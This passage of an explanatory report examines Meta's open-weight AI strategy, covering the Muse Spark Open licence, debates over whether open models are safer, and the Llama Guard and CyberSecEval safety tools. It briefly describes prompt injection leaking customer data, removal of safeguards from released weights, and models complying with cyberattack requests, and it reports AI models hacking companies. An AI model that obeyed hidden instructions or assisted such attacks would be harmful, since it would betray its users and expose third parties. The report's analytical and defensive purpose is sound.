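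Meta also said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, after extra safety training. The model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token. A few days earlier, Meta had unveiled a better model to sell, the closed Muse Wonder, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed close to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

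### The Muse licence

Meta released Muse Spark Open with a new licence and what it calls "limited commercial terms". Developers may adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that products built with the model must display a "Built with" label, and that the licence forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

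The main restriction is that companies selling the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement with Meta above a certain revenue. Riley puts the threshold at $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months, while Lambert puts it at $20 million a month, twelve times as much.

Riley's figure is probably the right one. It matches the description in Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) of the licence for Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. That licence requires hosts to have a separate agreement if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, did use $20 million a month as the point at which products had to display the model's name, so the two rules are easy to confuse.

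Huxiu also explains that such clauses are aimed at large companies. The threshold counts a company's total revenue, not just what it earns from hosting models. A cloud giant that has only just begun to offer Kimi K3 may therefore need a deal with Moonshot immediately, while a startup that earns $19 million a year, all from hosting models, doesn't need one. Moonshot was negotiating for up to 30% of hosts' revenue.

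So by late 2026 Meta's terms were fairly ordinary, as was its choice of which model to restrict. Alibaba kept Apache 2.0 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and put commercial conditions on its flagship, much as Meta did with Glimmer and Spark Open. Other companies did not impose such conditions. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence and raised the peak-time price of its API by 350%.

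The revenue clause reaches many more companies than the 700-million-user threshold in Llama 2's licence, and its commercial purpose is clearer. The threshold mainly kept Meta's largest rivals from using Llama without permission. The new clause covers businesses that make money by running Meta's model for others, as Meta does through its own API.

The licence is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's August essay, in which he defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". According to Lambert, the Muse licence's conditions extend to the model's outputs, so it is legally unclear whether developers can safely use them as training data. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, but he still thinks the complicated terms are an unnecessary risk for a company trying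 to win developers back.

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, and Lambert agreed that it led "by quite some margin". He ranked it behind the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, which had both been out for about two months or more. Riley reported that in Meta's own tests, the model scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 85 for Kimi K3, but beat every listed rival on MCP-Atlas, a test of choosing and using software tools.

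The American lead was brief. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compared models by their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By that measure, the best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the best publicly available closed models. By December Meta was again a serious maker of open models, but it no longer led the field as it had in 2023 and 2024.

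### A principle or a commercial policy?

One can see all this as a principle with exceptions. Zuckerberg never promised to release everything, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel so in April 2024. Spisak and Edunov's commitment covered only "today's AI". Meta released the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 when it had no better model, and it released open weights again about four months after launching the closed Muse Spark. Osmani hoped Meta would reconsider, but accepted that competition, safety and regulation gave it reasons for caution.

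But the dates better fit a policy that follows commercial return. Meta was most open when it had no models to sell. According to Fortune, Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry while rivals earned more by selling access. Meta then closed its best models and began charging for them, and the large model it later opened came with a clause about hosts' revenue. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, rightly calls that release a reversal, though it was only a partial one.

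Safety doesn't explain the sequence very well. If Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April because it was too dangerous, it is odd that a stronger successor was fit for release in October, unless the extra safety training made the difference. Zuckerberg himself gave an organisational reason in August, saying that the new division was now up and running.

Spisak and Edunov said openly that release brought value back to the company, and a policy based on that value should change when the value does. The hard test of whether Meta held openness as a principle would be opening its best model while still selling it. Meta came close in August, when it promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but by the time it released them, it already had Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

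## Is AI safer when it is open, and what did Meta do about misuse?

Spisak and Edunov give no evidence in Meta's post for the belief that AI is "safer and better aligned" when it's open. (An aligned model behaves as people intend.) Others made the case more fully, with three main arguments.

One argument for openness is that more people will find more faults. GPB's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence* reports that when Meta released Llama 2, Clegg spoke of an "army of experts" who could track how people used the technology. Another argument is that outside researchers need a model's weights to study it properly, because they can then examine its workings and repeat each other's tests without asking the owner. A third argument is about power. New America's *Responsible Use* quotes an open letter that called the idea that only tight, proprietary control can protect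 society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

The research argument is the hardest to dispute. The power argument is about who should control AI, and a widely shared model can still be dangerous. The argument about faults comes from ordinary software, where finding a fault usually leads to a fix that everyone can install. If someone discovers that Llama 2 gives dangerous advice, Meta can train a better Llama 3, but it can't change the copies of Llama 2 that people already have.

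Meta didn't apply its belief in openness to every model. A month before Llama 2 came out, it dropped a plan to release an open version of Voicebox, a model that imitates human voices, because it feared that people would use it to deceive others. So Meta already accepted that some models are safer closed, and the useful question is which ones.

### What did Meta ask of developers?

Meta put most of its safety work on Llama 2 into the chat version. Its staff trained that version on examples of safe answers, rewarded it for answers that human raters preferred, and red-teamed it repeatedly. Meta also released the plain version, so anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without this training could download one. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) recommends that developers who choose the plain version do the safety tuning themselves.

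The guide has four stages. Suppose that an online pharmacy wants to build a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines.

1. **Choose the use.** The pharmacy works out who could get hurt, such as a customer who follows a wrong answer about a dose. Meta suggests an internal risk assessment, perhaps with interviews of likely users.
2. **Fine-tune the model.** The pharmacy writes a content policy, which might allow the chatbot to explain a leaflet but not to recommend a dose for a baby. It then collects suitable examples, trains the model on them and tests the result. If many customers write in Spanish, it needs Spanish examples, since Llama 2 learned mostly from English. Meta also wants subject experts to judge the red-teaming results, so the pharmacy should involve pharmacists.
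3. **Filter what goes in and comes out.** A list of banned words is easy to make, but Meta warns that sexual terms can be legitimate in medicine. A crude list could stop the chatbot from answering questions about contraception. A classifier, which judges meaning, works better but is harder to build.
4. **Be open with users.** The pharmacy tells customers that they are talking to a machine, lets them flag bad answers and has staff review the reports.

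This is sensible advice, but the pharmacy has to do nearly all of the work. Meta writes that developers "are responsible for assessing risks" in their own products, which is reasonable because Meta can't know whether a given copy of Llama is being used in a pharmacy or a video game. But the guide consists of recommendations, which help only developers who want to build a safe product. Meta also acknowledged the limits of safety training. It told developers to expect that even well-tested safeguards "may be subverted", so it recommended filters as well.

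### Could Meta enforce its use policy?

For people with worse intentions, Meta had Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. Everyone who uses Llama 2 agrees not to use it to:

- break the law or violate other people's rights, for example by writing malware, harassing people or practising medicine without a licence;
- do things that risk death or injury, including work on weapons, warfare, illegal drugs or the operation of critical infrastructure;
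- deceive people through fraud, disinformation, spam or output passed off as human writing;
- conceal known dangers of an AI system from the people who use it.

The owner of a closed model can notice that a customer keeps asking for malware and close the account. Meta can't see what people do with Llama on their own computers, so it relied on others to report violations and unlicensed use to an email address given in the guide.

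If a report of misuse named a company, Meta could withdraw the company's licence or sue, and a cloud provider could cut it off. That gives an established business a reason to obey the licence. The licence is unlikely to deter an anonymous fraudster, who is already risking prison.

Spisak and Edunov described only intentions in the post, but Meta gave a fuller account of its safety work a few weeks later. Before its AI Safety Summit that November, the UK government (2023) asked leading AI companies to describe their policies in nine areas. Meta answered on 20 October, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. By AGORA's summary, Meta cited extensive evaluations, red teaming, information sharing and its commitments to the White House.

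But the government's questions suited closed models better. Two of the nine areas it asked about were protecting a model's weights from theft and monitoring how customers misuse it. A company that gives its weights away can't do much about either. Meta has to take most of the safety measures available for an open model before releasing it.

### Purple Llama

Purple Llama was the first clear delivery on Spisak and Edunov's promise of "new tools". In computer security, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it, so the name "Purple" stands for doing both. Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) reported that Meta said it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers, and that the White House was pressing AI companies to do more about safety.

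Llama Guard was the part that developers could put straight into a product. It is a 7B Llama 2 model that Meta fine-tuned to classify messages in a conversation as safe or unsafe. A developer gives it a list of risk types along with a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the type of risk. Meta's original list had six types: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Developers could rewrite the list without retraining the model. The pharmacy would probably need to narrow the controlled substances type, or Llama Guard might flag ordinary questions about painkillers.

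Meta's researchers compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service on a scale where 1 is perfect. On OpenAI's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service 0.856. On ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts to a chatbot, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588, but 0.626 is still a poor score for a filter meant for real users. Llama Guard was therefore about as good as a leading closed service, and developers could run it themselves and adapt it.

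CyberSecEval tested whether a model would write insecure code and whether it would help with cyberattacks. For the first test, Meta's researchers found places in public software where programmers had written unsafe code. They gave a model the lines before the unsafe code, or an instruction to write similar code, and scanned its output for known weaknesses. For the second, they asked the model to assist with various kinds of cyberattack and used another model to judge whether its answers would help.

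CyberSecEval tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, the models wrote insecure code 30% of the time and complied with 53% of the requests for help with attacks. More capable models tended to write more insecure code. The 30% isn't the rate to expect in everyday programming, because the tests used places where humans had already made mistakes. The 53% measures how willing the models were to help more than how dangerous their help was, since an answer can be helpful without giving an attacker anything new.

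Willison was disappointed by the whole project. He thought that both CyberSecEval tests mattered much less than prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. He complained that the guide mentioned prompt injection only once and described it wrongly. He was right about the description, because Meta had defined prompt injection as an attempt "to circumvent content restrictions", which is closer to jailbreaking. If the pharmacy's chatbot could read emails and look up orders, a hidden instruction could make it send one customer's order history to another, and a filter for violence or drugs would not catch it.

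In April 2024 Meta added Llama Guard 2, which covers more types of risk, and revised its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), where it was more open about the drawbacks of making models safer. A model that refuses more questions about scams will also refuse more people who want to protect themselves from scams, and Meta thought developers probably couldn't avoid this trade-off. In July Meta released CyberSecEval 3, Llama Guard 3, which works in several languages, and Prompt Guard, a tool against prompt injection that at least addressed the gap Willison had complained about.

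Meta has replaced some of the old names. *Build the future of AI*, the front page of its developer site, lists the safety tools as "Llama Protections", and by April 2026 Meta was calling its advice for developers the Developer Use Guide.

Purple Llama made it easier for honest developers to build safer products, but it only weakly supports the claim that openness makes AI safer. A developer who wants to cause harm won't install Llama Guard. Meta could also have released both tools while keeping its main models closed.

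### The case against releasing weights

On 29 September 2023, two days after the post, protesters led by the activist Holly Elmore gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office. They accused the company of "irreversible proliferation", arguing that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, as Meta had learned from the Llama 1 leak.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published a more detailed case on the same day in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They accepted that openness had done a lot of good in software and that releasing most AI models was fine. But they worried about much more capable models that might arrive soon, because people who hold the weights can remove the maker's safeguards, and faults in a model are harder to fix than faults in ordinary code. They thought some of these models might be too risky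 to release, and suggested other ways to get some of the benefits of openness, such as giving vetted researchers deeper access to a closed model.

This doesn't quite contradict Spisak and Edunov if they meant only the models of 2023. But they wrote about "state-of-the-art" AI, which changes as new models are released.

Defenders of open models usually reply that critics should look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other software. Someone who uses Llama 2 to write a phishing email, for example, could have written one without it. Llama might still let a criminal write thousands of better ones, so the reply doesn't settle the dispute, but it gives both sides something to measure. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in early 2024 and found that most studies of open models' risks hadn't measured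 marginal risk.

The US government took a position close to this view. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments that year on models with widely available weights. Meta (2024) repeated in its submission that an open approach leads to "better, safer products". The NTIA's July 2024 report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that point or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The report supported releasing the models of 2024, but it stopped well short of endorsing Meta's claim that openness makes AI safer.

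If companies use the best open model already available as the baseline for judging each new model, every step can look small while the total risk becomes large. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post about the company's earlier safety policy, similarly treats it as a loophole that Meta measured a model's contribution against existing resources.

Meta's newer policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), has a stricter baseline. It considers catastrophic outcomes that people can't currently bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so Meta can't dismiss a danger just because a rival's model already poses it.

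By 2026 the objections about recall and safeguards were close to official consensus. The second *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published that February, recognised the value of open-weight models for research and for people with few resources. It also warned that developers can't recall them, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them without being monitored. The marginal-risk reply still has some force, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by months and defenders can use the better models first. But the owner of a closed model can refuse a request or ban a user, so an open model that is six months behind may still give an attacker help they couldn't get from a closed one.

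### Meta's position in 2026

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had argued that open models should cause fewer accidents because more people can inspect them. He also expected large institutions with more computing power to limit deliberate harm by smaller attackers, provided that both had access to similar models.

He took this further in the essay Meta published in August 2026. He argued that one person with sole access to a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses, and all systems would become more secure. He also wanted the strongest labs to give the government early versions of their models so that it could fix critical systems before the models were released.

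The argument is most convincing for cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender can use the same model to find the same fault. Even there, the defender has to repair every copy of the software, while the attacker needs only one unrepaired copy. In biology, a defender can't patch people's bodies the way an engineer patches a server. Zuckerberg partly recognised this, calling for controls on the physical production of harmful materials and faster approval of treatments. He also wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. That could be too late for open weights, since a new strategy would affect only later models.

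Wide access also doesn't require open weights. Meta could give billions of people a powerful model through its apps and still be able to block misuse. Most of the essay argues for sharing AI widely, and much less of it is relevant to whether people should be able to download the weights.

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics objected to Zuckerberg's essay for different reasons. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called for a pause on advanced AI. His objection applies to building superintelligence at all, whether open or closed. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for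 the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that people need open models to defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking. But he thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, which is a fair criticism because the essay argues for spreading power.

Meta has become more cautious in practice. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed. Citing security as a reason to keep its best model closed suggests that Meta no longer believes state-of-the-art AI is always safer when open.

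It has also replaced general assurances with a procedure. Under the April framework, Meta normally tests a model before adding safeguards and assigns it one of three levels of risk, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control:

| Level | What the model could do | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Not contribute substantially to any catastrophic scenario | May release it |
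| High | Contribute substantially if released | Add safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate before release |
| Critical | Contribute substantially during development, or make a scenario possible that nothing else would, with no way to mitigate the risk in the planned release | Restrict access to the weights, and continue only if safeguards bring the risk down |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) commits the company to the same standards for open and closed models. But some of the protections it describes, such as filters in Meta's products and automated monitoring of live traffic, depend on Meta running the model. In the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's testers accordingly judged the risks of the original, closed Muse Spark acceptable "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That judgement doesn't apply to a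 model that people run themselves.

Before releasing Muse Spark Open in October, Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public. It also evaluated the model under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and reported that its safeguards were strong and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results in the model card (the technical summary that accompanies the weights) and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

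The announcement doesn't say whether Muse Spark Open was below the danger threshold before Meta added the safeguards. This matters most for an open model because anyone who downloads it can remove them. Their removal matters much less if the model was already below the threshold than if Meta needed the extra training to bring the risk down.
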